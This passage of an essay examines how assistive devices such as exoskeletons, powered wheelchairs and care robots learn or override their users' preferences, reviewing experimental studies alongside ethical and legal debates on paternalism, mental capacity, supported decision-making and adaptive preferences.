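Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, had ten non-disabled people walk in a hip exoskeleton under nine conditions, for ten minutes each. After each change, participants indicated whether they preferred the new condition to the previous one. Their preferences did not correlate with how much metabolic energy they used. Nine of the ten preferred help swinging the leg forward, although help pushing it back tended to save more energy (8.4% against 6.1% at the best average timings, compared with wearing the exoskeleton unpowered).

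Young and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a poor way to find the most energy-efficient timing. That seems right, but it counts against user feedback only if the goal is to save energy. If the goal is to find the timing people like, the same results suggest that metabolic energy use is a poor guide.

The two aims may not conflict much in practice. Schäfer and colleagues gave 11 people without walking impairments a thumbstick that adjusted four timings on a hip exoskeleton. Participants took about 11 minutes to find their preferred settings, and these varied widely. On average, the settings reduced energy use by 16.6% compared with wearing the exoskeleton without assistance, or by an estimated 13.1% compared with not wearing it. Moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change the saving. A fairly wide range of settings may therefore save about the same amount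 of energy, so a wearer could choose among them by feel.

The participants' sense of control still fell, from 0.80 out of 1 without help to 0.49 with the help they had tuned themselves. Choosing how a machine pushes evidently doesn't make the push feel like one's own movement. The researchers had also fixed the maximum force, so the participants couldn't choose how hard the machine pushed.

### Learning from a series of choices

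Most people would find it easier to say which of two walking patterns they prefer than to score one out of ten. Preference-based tuning uses these comparisons. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes a system that offers the wearer two assistance profiles, then presents another to compare with the one they chose.

1. The wearer tries two settings.
2. The wearer picks one, or says they have no preference.
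3. A model uses the choice to revise its estimate of each setting's utility, a number that represents how much the wearer likes it.
4. Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding a good option in few trials, selects the next settings to compare.
5. The process repeats, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

The third step needs a rule that connects utility with choices. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, use the logistic formula:

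probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(utility of A − utility of B) / c])

The constant c represents how inconsistent the person's choices are. With c = 1, equal utilities give a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. With c = 2, a gap of 1 gives only 62%. The formula allows someone to sometimes pick the setting they like less, especially when the two feel similar.

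The model then applies Bayes' rule, much as a robot does when it infers a goal. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the wearer preferring long steps by one unit of utility and preferring short steps by one unit. If the wearer picks long steps, the probability that they prefer them rises to 73%, and if they do so again, it rises to 88%. The model also assumes that similar settings have similar utilities. If a wearer picks 16-centimetre steps over 10-centimetre ones, the model therefore raises its estimate of the utility of 15-centimetre steps too, even if the wearer hasn't tried them.

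Bayesian optimisation has to balance trying settings that already look good against trying settings whose utility is still uncertain. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each setting's estimated utility and picks the setting with the highest total. For example, one setting might have an estimate of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another an estimate of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 1.0. With a multiple of one, their totals are 2.2 and 2.5, so the wearer would try the second setting next, even though its estimate is lower.

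Three non-disabled people used an early version of this method to tune Atalante's step length. After 20 trials, they ranked three step lengths without knowing which was which, and their rankings matched the model's. Tucker and colleagues later extended the method to six settings, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten possible values for each setting would give a million combinations, far too many to try. Six non-disabled people each completed 30 trials and then compared the combination the model rated best with four random alternatives. Four people always preferred the top-rated combination, one preferred it three of the four times, and one preferred it only once.

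These six people also seemed to value different things. One person's choices all fitted a formula that rewarded a more dynamic walk, in which the body's weight moves ahead of the supporting foot, while another's all fitted a formula that rewarded keeping the weight over the foot. Using either formula for everyone would have given one of these two people a walk they disliked.

### Twenty comparisons in a hip exoskeleton

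Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a faster method of this kind in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*. They tuned six numbers that set the timing and strength of a hip exoskeleton's help at three points in the stride. Their method replaces the logistic formula with one based on the normal distribution, which behaves similarly. It also draws most of its new candidate settings from the region that the wearer's earlier choices favoured.

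Five non-disabled adults in their twenties, all of whom had used the exoskeleton before, made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. Each session took about 21 minutes, including a final check in which they compared the tuned settings with random ones. They chose the tuned settings 90.7% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model learned something about what the participants liked, but random settings are easy to beat. A harder test would have compared the tuned settings with an engineer's default or with settings tuned to save energy. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether the participants' preferences differed from the most efficient settings.

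Liu and colleagues report that the tuned settings reduced energy use on a treadmill by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with wearing the 3.8-kilogram exoskeleton switched off. Compared with not wearing it, which is the more realistic alternative, the reduction was 8.6% to 13.0%, and on an 800-metre outdoor route it was 4.5%. Only two or three of the five participants did these tests, too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

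The wearers chose freely, but only after the engineers had decided which six numbers to tune and restricted them to a range they considered safe. This is sensible for a machine that pushes on someone's hips, but the range resembles a robot's goal set, since the model can never find a setting outside it.

A model meant to learn the user's preferences could also end up learning someone else's. Liu and colleagues suggest that in rehabilitation the model could learn from clinicians' evaluations as well as patients' feedback. When a participant in their study had no preference, the software recorded one vote for each setting. If a patient preferred one setting and a clinician the other, and both votes counted equally, the record would look the same as if the patient had no preference. Clinicians may know things about a patient's gait that the patient can't feel, but their judgements should be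 recorded separately so that disagreements are visible.

No participant in these tests of preference-based tuning was disabled. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. A person who cannot feel their legs might judge a walking pattern by their balance or by the pull of the straps on their chest. They might also tire long before the twentieth comparison.

### Asking for more or less help

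A simpler approach is to let people adjust the machine themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tried this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Participants used a joystick to guide a robotic arm towards objects on a table, while the arm blended their commands with its own. Three numbers determined how much the arm helped: how confident it had to be about the goal before it started helping, how confident it had to be to give the most help, and the maximum amount of help it could give.

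Participants first tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels. They then asked for changes by saying things like "more" or "a little less", and an operator adjusted the numbers. If someone asked for more and then immediately for less, the next change was half as big. This took ten minutes on average.

Each participant could give any weight to speed, effort, comfort or the pleasure of steering. The team never specified what participants should optimise, and no engineer had to write down their preferences.

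Their choices suggest that they cared about more than speed. They had already tried the maximum level of help, so they knew what they would give up by choosing less. In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, they still settled on a level that made them clearly slower, and in 14 they settled on one that made them switch joystick modes more often.

When participants readjusted the arm for a second task, those with spinal cord injuries tended to increase its help, while those without injuries tended to reduce it, even though reducing it made them slower. Four injured men are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference is a reason to doubt that the settings non-disabled volunteers choose for an exoskeleton would suit the people who need one.

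Even here, the researchers had decided that "more" meant help that started earlier, reached its maximum sooner and was stronger. None of the requests they list changed the starting point alone, so someone who wanted help earlier but no stronger may have had no simple way to ask for it.

Direct adjustment can be very quick when there are only a few settings. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse studied people's preferences for ankle exoskeletons in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (2022). According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), participants touched points on a blank grid, without being told that one direction changed the force and the other its timing. Height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on what people preferred.

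| Machine and method | Numbers tuned | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle exoskeleton, blank grid (first-time users) | 2 | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Robotic arm, spoken requests | 3 | 10 minutes |
| Hip exoskeleton, thumbstick | 4 | 11 minutes |
| Hip exoskeleton, choices between pairs | 6 | 21 minutes, including the final check |
| Atalante, choices and suggestions | 6 | About an hour |

The machines differ too much to compare fairly, but direct adjustment probably becomes harder as the number of settings grows. Schäfer and colleagues found that people changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and that some never explored part of the range, so they could easily have missed a better combination. A machine that learns from the wearer's choices searches more systematically, and the wearer needs only two signals. Someone who uses sip-and-puff could sip to choose the first setting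 and puff to choose the second.

The disadvantage is that the machine then acts on a model's estimate of what the person values, and the person may be unable to tell why it chose a particular setting. With direct adjustment, users can reduce the assistance without explaining why. The methods can also be combined. Atalante's wearers chose between steps and could also ask for a longer or shorter step after each trial. It seems best to let the model find a good starting point and then let the user adjust it.

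### A wheelchair that regulates effort

PulseRide, an experimental wheelchair, is personalised in a different sense (Zahid, Scott and colleagues, 2025). It is an ordinary manual wheelchair with added motors, and a program uses data from a heart-rate sensor on the user's body to learn when to turn them on. The aim is for the user to get moderate exercise without becoming exhausted.

The user first pushes the chair for 45 seconds each at what feels like low, medium and high effort. The program uses measurements from these trials to work out which heart rates count as moderate for that person. The user helps define "moderate", but the designers chose moderate effort as the goal. The program's formula treats a heart rate below this zone, or far above it, as a failure.

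Zahid and colleagues describe a switch that cuts the power but no control for choosing a different target. Someone who wanted an easier ride to a job interview, so as not to arrive sweating, therefore couldn't set one. They could only accept the designers' target or switch off the motors and push unaided.

The designers had good reasons for the target. Inactivity contributes to obesity and loss of fitness among wheelchair users, and pushing a chair is one of the few kinds of exercise many of them can do. But pushing also injures people. In studies that Zahid and colleagues cite, 42% to 66% of manual wheelchair users reported shoulder pain. Someone with a bad shoulder may care much more about the number of pushes than about their heart rate.

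In five-minute tests with ten non-disabled people, PulseRide kept heart rates in the moderate zone 85.6% of the time on a smooth floor, compared with 72% in the manual chair. On carpet, the figures were 73.2% and 42.8%. Arm-muscle contractions, a rough measure of pushing, fell by an average of 41.9% on the smooth floor. However, one participant's muscles contracted more often with PulseRide than without it, though their time in the moderate zone barely changed (95.3% against 94%). This was a success by the program's objective, but it would have been a poor result for someone trying to protect their shoulders.

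Heart rate may also be a misleading measure of effort for some disabled users. An injury high in the spinal cord can weaken the nerve signals that speed up the heart, so a person could be working very hard without their heart rate rising much. The three efforts at the start partly allow for this, but if the person's heart rate hardly changes between them, the program has little information about how hard the person is working.

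PulseRide's target is the user's own if they chose the device to get fitter, but the same program would be paternalistic if an insurer supplied it in place of a powered wheelchair because exercise would be good for them. A dial with settings such as "exercise", "spare my arms" and "just get me there" would solve most of this problem. It might also lead to more exercise, since Zahid and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to keep exercising at an intensity they prefer than at one based strictly on physiology.

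### Tiredness, slow harm and practice

A tired person may choose differently from a rested one. Liu and colleagues gave their participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and limited each day's testing to two hours. But their model, like most, treats every choice as evidence about one fixed set of preferences. If a wearer picks gentle help in the third comparison and strong help in the eighteenth, the model can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of the settings being compared. Repeating an early comparison at the end would help show whether fatigue had changed the wearer's choices. Someone whose energy varies a lot might also want separate settings for the morning and the evening.

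Users who choose a setting within a few minutes also can't take account of harm that develops over years. Most of the pushes that eventually injure a wheelchair user's shoulder probably feel fine at the time. Sensors can partly make up for this weakness of tuning by preference. If the screen showed that one setting put 20% more load on the shoulder, the user might accept it for an afternoon out but not for every day. If engineers exclude harmful settings, they should tell the user where the limit is and why, because the user might otherwise assume that the machine can do no more.

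Preferences also shift as people get used to a machine. In the ankle exoskeleton study, first-time users wanted more help as they gained experience, and experienced users wanted much more than beginners, according to the University of Michigan. Schäfer and colleagues cite another study in which people's energy use kept falling until they had practiced walking for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. A 20-minute tuning session on the first day may therefore find settings that suit only a beginner. Gopinath and colleagues point out that disabled users' needs can also change because rehabilitation improves their abilities or a progressive disease reduces them.

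Users therefore need to be able to adjust the machine at home, with controls they can work themselves. In the robotic arm study, an operator had to enter each change. If only a clinic can unlock an exoskeleton's settings, someone who wants stronger help in the second week may have to wait months for an appointment, and until then they are left with the settings they chose on the first day.

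## When safety or incapacity is given as a reason to override the user

Powered wheelchairs often have limits that the driver never chose, whereas people who can't change their exoskeleton's settings at home have at least chosen them once. The engineers, clinicians or care homes that impose the wheelchair limits usually cite safety. If the driver has dementia, they may add that the driver can't judge the danger. These are probably the best reasons for overriding a user, but a reason that justifies one restriction may not justify another. For example, the risk of hitting a toddler may justify slowing a wheelchair when one is nearby, but not taking the wheelchair away.

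### From a vibration to a refusal

The Strutt ev¹, a powered wheelchair with built-in sensors, can override its driver in several ways. According to Strutt's *User Manual*, the joystick vibrates near an obstacle in manual mode, but the driver has to brake and steer. In Co-Pilot mode, the chair also slows down and brakes by itself. In Co-Pilot+ mode, it steers around obstacles, and it may reverse or turn around if it finds no way past.

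LUCI is an add-on for other companies' wheelchairs that uses sensors and a computer to slow or stop the chair before collisions and drop-offs. Its maker said in a safety report in Mobility Management (2021) that drivers can press a button to turn this protection off for 20 seconds. They might do this to push a door open with the footplate or to jam the chair against a surface for a safe transfer.

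| Form of override | Example | What the driver can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Joystick vibrates | Ignore it |
| Slowing or stopping | LUCI, Strutt's Co-Pilot | Press a button |
| Steering away | Strutt's Co-Pilot+ | Return to manual mode |
| Automatic speed limit on slopes | Strutt ev¹ | Nothing (Strutt forbids bypassing it) |
| Permanent speed cap | Set by a clinician or dealer | Ask them to change it |
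| Refusal of the chair | Failed driving assessment | Appeal, or buy one privately |

A permanent speed cap is cruder than automatic slowing because it applies on an empty path as well as in a crowded corridor. On many powered wheelchairs, a therapist or dealer sets the cap with software that the driver doesn't have. One reader of New Mobility's *Testing the Strutt ev¹* wrote, "If you can't control it, you don't own it!" and asked whether users could get such software for that chair.

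Drivers need a way to overrule the wheelchair partly because its sensors make mistakes. In its maker's own tests, LUCI stopped the chair before contact about 95% of the time and had a false-positive rate of about 4% (Mobility Management doesn't give the number of trials). If that means 4% of approaches to objects, someone who makes 50 a day would have to overrule about two mistaken stops a day. Strutt's *Driving Smart* (2026) warns that the company's chair may stop for tall grass or for obstacles that aren't there, and that it can't detect a drop behind it.

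Steering away keeps the chair moving, but it interferes with the driver's direction as well as their speed. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues added steering to LUCI. When LUCI would otherwise slow the chair a lot, their program compares 21 directions within 60 degrees of the driver's. Each direction gets up to 125 points for safety and loses up to about 52 for departing from the driver's command. If the driver's direction gets 25 points for safety, and a direction 40 degrees to its left gets 100 but loses 35, the chair goes left. Loke and colleagues deliberately gave safety more weight, and they acknowledge that this can redirect the chair more aggressively.

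Four wheelchair users tried the system, and three completed the repeated driving sessions. A man who used sip-and-puff had 16 safety incidents without help, 9 with LUCI and 3 with the added steering. A man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision had 33 without help, 4 with LUCI and 7 with the added steering. He rated his driving highest with the added steering, but thought he would be less likely to use it in daily life and preferred a gentler setting. With so few people, the differences between the two kinds of help may not mean much, but they suggest the best form of override varies from person to person.

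People with dementia often can't choose between these forms because they are denied a powered wheelchair altogether. Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Powered Wheelchair for Users with Dementia*, describe care-home residents with cognitive impairment as currently excluded from using powered wheelchairs. Better sensors don't necessarily change this. Strutt, for example, holds the driver responsible for safety in every mode, and its manual tells people who can't operate the chair safely because of cognitive limitations that they "must not use it". The rule is understandable, but it excludes some of the people who might benefit most from automatic braking.

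### What care-home residents thought of being overridden

Some of the same researchers later tested three kinds of override with ten residents of care homes in British Columbia. The residents were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Five had previously been refused a powered wheelchair. A researcher inconspicuously simulated the automation with a second joystick, though the team told participants about this before each session.

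In the first mode, the chair slowed and stopped near obstacles. In the second, it steered away from them. In the third, it drove itself to the destination, though the resident could stop it. Each resident tried all three in five situations, such as entering an elevator or parking under a table, and ranked them after each situation, producing 50 rankings.

They preferred steering to stopping in 28 rankings and stopping to steering in 9, with no clear preference in the rest. They also preferred steering to automatic driving, by 26 to 17. Many disliked losing momentum, and one complained that stopping made a short journey take hours. But the man who found stopping unhelpful in a hallway was frustrated when the chair steered while he backed into a parking space, because he thought he could do it himself.

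They also disagreed about the warnings. Some found the vibrations useful, while one woman grew tired of the voice that announced each intervention. One man objected to spoken directions because he sometimes wanted to go his own way. One woman often fell asleep in automatic mode and worried that she would forget how to drive if she used it all the time. Her worry is a good objection to overriding people more than necessary, since doing so could gradually create the incapacity used to justify it.

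Residents still wanted automatic driving sometimes. A man with Parkinson's disease said he would use it when his symptoms made movement difficult, and others mentioned tiredness or crowded corridors. Every participant said at some point that they preferred driving to being driven, so they seem to have wanted to choose when to use automation, much as the disabled diners did with feeding robots.

The trial has important limits. The human operator made almost no mistakes, the chair's starting speed was about a quarter of walking pace, and there was no mode without assistance, so the residents were comparing good overrides with one another. The trial did not require them to live with a speed cap, though the five who had been refused a chair had already experienced the most severe override.

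### Bystanders, unseen steps and accepted risks

One woman in the trial, who was often confused, wanted the chair to go where she chose, even if that was the wrong place, as long as it didn't hurt anyone. This is close to Mill's harm principle. A powered wheelchair can weigh more than 100 kilograms, and many people in care-home corridors are frail. Slowing the chair near them is not paternalism, because the reason is their safety, not the driver's.

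Protecting bystanders justifies only as much interference as their safety requires. If a care home limits the speed of a resident's wheelchair to protect people in the corridor, it should be willing to lift the limit in an empty garden. If it isn't, it probably has another reason as well. Refusing the resident the wheelchair altogether requires stronger evidence, such as repeated collisions despite training and automatic braking.

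A driver heading for a step they haven't seen is much like the person on Mill's damaged bridge. Stopping the chair is soft paternalism if the driver can then go ahead. LUCI's override button fits this well because the chair can't detect whether the driver has seen the step, but the driver can show that they have by pressing the button. However, according to Mobility Management, LUCI lets most chairs drive down steps of about 3 to 4 inches, if the chair can handle them. This limit protects the driver from tipping over, but not from an unexpected jolt, which could be painful for someone with a spinal injury, so a soft paternalist would want the chair to at least warn the driver.

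Each driver also has to be able to use the button. Loke and colleagues let theirs be moved to a switch each person could reach. But a driver with memory loss might reach the button easily and forget what it does. For that driver, a stop intended as temporary becomes permanent, which turns soft paternalism into hard paternalism even though the program hasn't changed. A spoken prompt would help, but it might not suit the woman who was tired of the voice.

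Suppose Ruth wants to drive her wheelchair down a steep grassy bank to join her friends for a picnic by the lake. She has seen the slope and knows the chair could tip over. Stopping her for her own good would be hard paternalism. Her friends can tell her they think it's a bad idea, or offer to carry the picnic up to her, but the decision is hers if nobody is in the way at the bottom.

New Mobility's reviewer, who has quadriplegia, felt in control of the Strutt ev¹ except that it wouldn't let him "do anything stupid". He added that he sometimes enjoys doing stupid things in his manual wheelchair. He tried a demonstration version, and the later manual describes a mode that would restrict drivers less. Strutt still prohibits drivers from bypassing the speed limit on slopes. This is hard paternalism if its only purpose is to protect drivers who understand the danger. Strutt may also want to protect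 bystanders or avoid lawsuits, and those reasons need separate arguments.

### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, gave the best-known argument against overprotection in a 1972 essay on the "dignity of risk". Perske had visited services in Sweden and Denmark that let people with intellectual disabilities face many of the ordinary risks of work and community life. The argument is roughly this:

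1. Ordinary life involves risks, and people develop by facing them.
2. Protecting someone from every risk keeps them from that development and treats them as incapable of it.
3. So caregivers should allow people to take reasonable risks, even though some of them will get hurt.

Perske's argument works well for a young man learning to use a bus, who may get lost but will probably learn from it. It is less convincing for someone with dementia, who may not remember getting lost and may be less able to cope next time. A broken hip could also take away far more of their freedom than a locked door would. An opponent could therefore accept everything Perske says about development and still argue that protection would better preserve the independence this person has left.

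Institutions may also use the language of dignity to excuse neglect. An understaffed care home saves money by letting residents go out alone, and it can describe this as respect for their dignity. In Barclay's example, the people around Rose similarly thought they were respecting her when they left her welfare out of the deliberation.

I think the first objection defeats the claim about development in some cases, but not the claim about dignity.

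Non-disabled adults take many risks that teach them nothing, and nobody makes them justify a motorcycle ride as a learning experience. But taking a risk has dignity only if the person has some awareness of the risk. Someone who falls down stairs they hadn't noticed gains no dignity from the fall. Perske's argument therefore supports letting Ruth go down the bank, but it doesn't tell us what to do when it is unclear whether a person understands the danger.

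### Capacity for one decision at one time

Many legal systems answer that question with a test of decision-making capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. This means that they can't do at least one of four things:

- understand the relevant information;
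- retain it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it; or
- communicate a decision.

Others must presume that an adult has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding otherwise. An unwise choice isn't enough to show incapacity. If the person lacks capacity, others must decide in the person's best interests and consider less restrictive options.

A diagnosis of dementia therefore does little to establish whether someone can make a particular decision. A person might be able to decide whether to drive to the dining room but not whether to cross a main road, or might understand the decision about the road in the morning but not in the evening. A permanent speed cap or a lifelong refusal of the wheelchair fits badly with a capacity test whose result can change within a day.

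Capacity also differs from driving skill. A therapist who watches a resident hit three door frames learns about the resident's steering, but not whether the resident understands that such collisions can break toes. The confused woman in British Columbia said that she wasn't a good driver and that her judgement wasn't always good, which suggests that she understood some of the risk quite well. Training or automatic steering might help with poor driving, but someone who can't weigh a risk needs help with the decision.

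Philosophers disagree about whether the test of capacity should be stricter for riskier decisions. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that it should. On their view, a resident might have the capacity to accept an escort across the road but not to refuse one, because refusing is more dangerous. Critics object that accepting and refusing require understanding the same facts, so a higher standard for refusal is a disguised form of paternalism. It seems reasonable to check more carefully when the danger is greater, but the resident shouldn't have to give better reasons just because the assessor dislikes the answer.

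### Article 12 and the best interpretation of a person's will

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. It requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to act on them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation.

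In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention argued that the convention forbids states from using a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, as a reason to deny someone legal capacity, and that tests like the English one discriminate against disabled people. It called on states to replace substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides based on the person's supposed best interests, with supported decision-making. Support could mean plain language, more time, or a trusted friend who helps the person explain what they want.

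Sometimes nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts. For these cases, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for the "best interpretation of will and preferences". A care worker should then ask what the person would choose, not what would be best for them.

The main objection is that abolition could harm the people it is meant to protect. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's position could undermine other rights, including the rights to health and life, for people whose illness temporarily prevents them from making decisions. Others point out that someone else has to decide for an unconscious person, whatever the law calls it. Informal support can also be easier to abuse than guardianship, since a relative who "helps" someone to decide may be steering them without court oversight.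 The committee requires safeguards against undue influence, but these are hard to enforce at home.

Canada reserved the right to keep substituted decision-making in some circumstances, and Australia declared that it understood the convention to allow it as a last resort. Spain replaced guardianship for disabled adults with a system of support in 2021, but a court can still appoint a representative in exceptional cases. The representative has to consider the person's history, values and beliefs. This seems a sensible compromise, because even when someone else makes the decision, they still have to address the committee's question of what the person would want.

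Answering that question requires inference, as does a robot's attempt to work out which door Ruth is heading for. Suppose a man with advanced dementia, who no longer speaks, drives to the front door of his care home every afternoon. Staff think there is a 70% chance that he is restless and a 30% chance that he wants a walk. One day he brings his coat. If he would do this 60% of the time when he wanted a walk and 10% of the time when he was restless, the probability that he wants a walk rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%.

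The staff can make the same mistakes as a robot. Their prior may reflect their experience of other residents instead of his own habits, and their list of explanations may leave out the real one, for example that he wants to get away from the television. Unlike a robot, though, they can ask his sister what he used to do at four o'clock, or open the door and see whether he looks pleased. And if he can still tell them what he wants, they have to listen to him, however confident they are in their estimate. When what someone wants now conflicts with what they have valued for decades, more evidence may not settle which to follow.

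### Where care robots leave the decision

ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project, is developing a robot to fetch things, help with meals and monitor health in older people's homes. Liedo had this robot in mind when ruling out paternalism towards competent older users. That rule depends on the intended users, who live fairly independently and whom Liedo presumes capable of autonomy. Liedo writes that someone who loses that capability is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot.

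Withdrawing the robot once its user is judged not competent is a simple rule, but it makes a great deal depend on a single judgement. Capacity can come and go within a day, and it would be harsh to take away someone's help with meals because they can no longer manage their medication. The rule might also make people hide their memory problems. Liedo warns about well-meant ageism, including the assumption that all older people need protection, and about interventions that make people more helpless than they were. Both warnings are reasons to change the robot's role gradually instead of withdrawing it.

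In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would remind residents of a Swiss nursing home about therapy sessions and accompany them there. They consulted 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks.

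Safety was among the four values that came up most often, and autonomy came up much less. Nobody asked participants to rank the two, so this difference doesn't show that they cared less about autonomy. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that safety mattered throughout the journey, whereas autonomy mostly arose when a resident refused to go.

On that question, all the groups agreed that the resident should have the final say, though everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. They disagreed about the journey back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers worried that residents who couldn't assess the danger might fall or get lost, and one said that "safety comes first" in such a situation. Missing therapy rarely causes immediate harm, so people may find it easier to respect a refusal of therapy than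 a wish to go somewhere alone.

Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept the resident's decision, and then notify staff, who can intervene if necessary. This is better than a robot that blocks the corridor, because a person who can talk to the resident makes the final judgement. But the robot's acceptance means very little if a nurse immediately turns the resident around. Notifying staff also reveals the resident's movements, and Zhong and Schmiedel would not allow health information to be revealed without consent. The proposal works best if staff and the resident have agreed beforehand on what would justify intervening.

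### Walter wants to go out alone

Walter, a hypothetical 79-year-old wheelchair user, has early Alzheimer's disease. Every Thursday morning he wants to drive to a café 700 metres away, across one busy road. His powered wheelchair brakes for obstacles. Last month he got lost on the way home, and a neighbour found him an hour later. His daughter wants the chair programmed to stop at the garden gate.

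When his therapist asks about the trip, Walter explains that he might get lost again or misjudge the traffic. He says he would rather take that chance than wait for his daughter to be free. By late afternoon he is often confused, and he sometimes sets off for a job he left fifteen years ago.

| Position | Thursday morning | Late afternoon, leaving for his old job |
|---|---|---|
| Harm principle alone | Slow the chair near pedestrians and try to persuade him | Unclear, since Mill meant the principle for people able to judge for themselves |
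| Soft paternalism | Check that he knows about the road, then let him go | Hold him back and explain |
| Hard paternalism | Stop him if the danger outweighs the value of the trip | Stop him |
| Mental Capacity Act | Let him go if he can make this decision | If he can't, decide in his best interests, with as little restriction as possible |
| General Comment No. 1 | Let him go and offer support | Find out what he wants, or act on the best interpretation of it |
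| Liedo | The robot must not overrule him | People decide, and he may no longer suit this kind of robot |
| Zhong and Schmiedel | Negotiate, accept his decision and tell someone | The same, with more reason for that person to intervene |

On Thursday morning, only a hard paternalist would clearly allow Walter's daughter to block the gate. Walter understands the danger and has a reason for accepting it. Getting lost once is evidence that he needs help with the route, but it doesn't show that he can't decide whether to go. He could practise the journey with someone, carry a phone, or choose a crossing with traffic lights.

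The afternoon case is harder. If Walter is about to drive into traffic because he thinks he is late for work, a passer-by may hold him back, as they might anyone who hadn't noticed a bus. This seems compatible with Article 12 because it doesn't depend on his having a disability. The positions differ more about what happens next. Someone deciding in his best interests might keep him indoors, while someone looking for the best interpretation of his will might conclude that he wants to feel useful or to get out, and go with him.

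His wheelchair can't make these judgements. A lock that came on at three o'clock would restrict him even on good afternoons, and a lock on the gate would also stop him going out on Thursdays. It would be better for Walter to decide beforehand, on a good morning, what the chair should do. He might agree to have it pause at the gate after three and call his daughter, or alert her if he has been off his usual route for ten minutes. Some of the technology already exists. According to New Atlas, LUCI can message an emergency contact if a chair tips over.

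Because Walter has consented, this arrangement isn't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, but his daughter should ask him before adding restrictions. They should also review it every few months as his memory changes. If he decides that he no longer wants her to receive the alerts, and he can still explain what might happen without them, she should turn them off.

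## When a person's expressed wish may not be what they value

Walter can tell his daughter to turn off the alerts because he understands what he is choosing. But someone can understand a choice and still ask for less than they would want if their life had gone differently. This is the strongest objection to robots that serve the goals people express. Ruth might say she doesn't care about cooking because she spent years without a robotic arm that could lift a pan, or because nobody told her that such arms exist. She might say it because she is exhausted at nine in the evening, or because her aide sighs whenever she asks for the flour. A robot that took her at her word would then be acting on a wish that came from her circumstances and may not reflect what she values.

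Carers can put pressure on someone without being unkind. *Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes a 74-year-old hospital patient in Barcelona who couldn't lift a spoon. Asked what mattered to him when someone fed him, he said, "I prefer my assistant to be comfortable." He may just have been considerate, but he relied on other people for every mouthful, which gave him good reason to want whatever made their job easier.

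### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the idea of an adaptive preference in 1983, using Aesop's fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Keeping the grapes from the fox seems to harm it even though it no longer wants them, because it stopped wanting them only when it found it couldn't have them. So it seems that more matters than whether people get what they want. For Elster, such a preference is suspect because it forms unconsciously in response to a lack of options, whereas deliberately cultivating a taste for lower-hanging fruit would be sensible planning.

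Martha Nussbaum objects that this test applies to too many preferences. As Begon explains in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, most people give up their childhood career plans without quite knowing why, and nobody concludes from this that they don't really like their jobs.

Nussbaum compares what people have settled for with a list of capabilities that she considers central to a human life. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) concludes that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Nussbaum's book chapter of the same name gives the example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other women report violence to the police. Her later view is good evidence that she had accepted the abuse because she had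 no better option and didn't know she had rights.

### Barnes's reply

Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). Some philosophers and psychologists explain this by adaptation. On their view, a man who says his life is good after a spinal cord injury is like the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and we can learn little from the man's report about how good his life is.

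Elizabeth Barnes has argued against this use of the idea since *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). To show that the man has settled for something worse, the sceptic has to assume that being disabled is worse, when his report was meant to help answer that question. The assumption lets the sceptic discount every disabled person who disagrees, so no testimony could count against it. The same reasoning would let us dismiss a gay man in a hostile town who says he is glad to be gay. Barnes therefore asks for independent evidence, and warns that without it the idea of adaptive preferences just entrenches existing biases.

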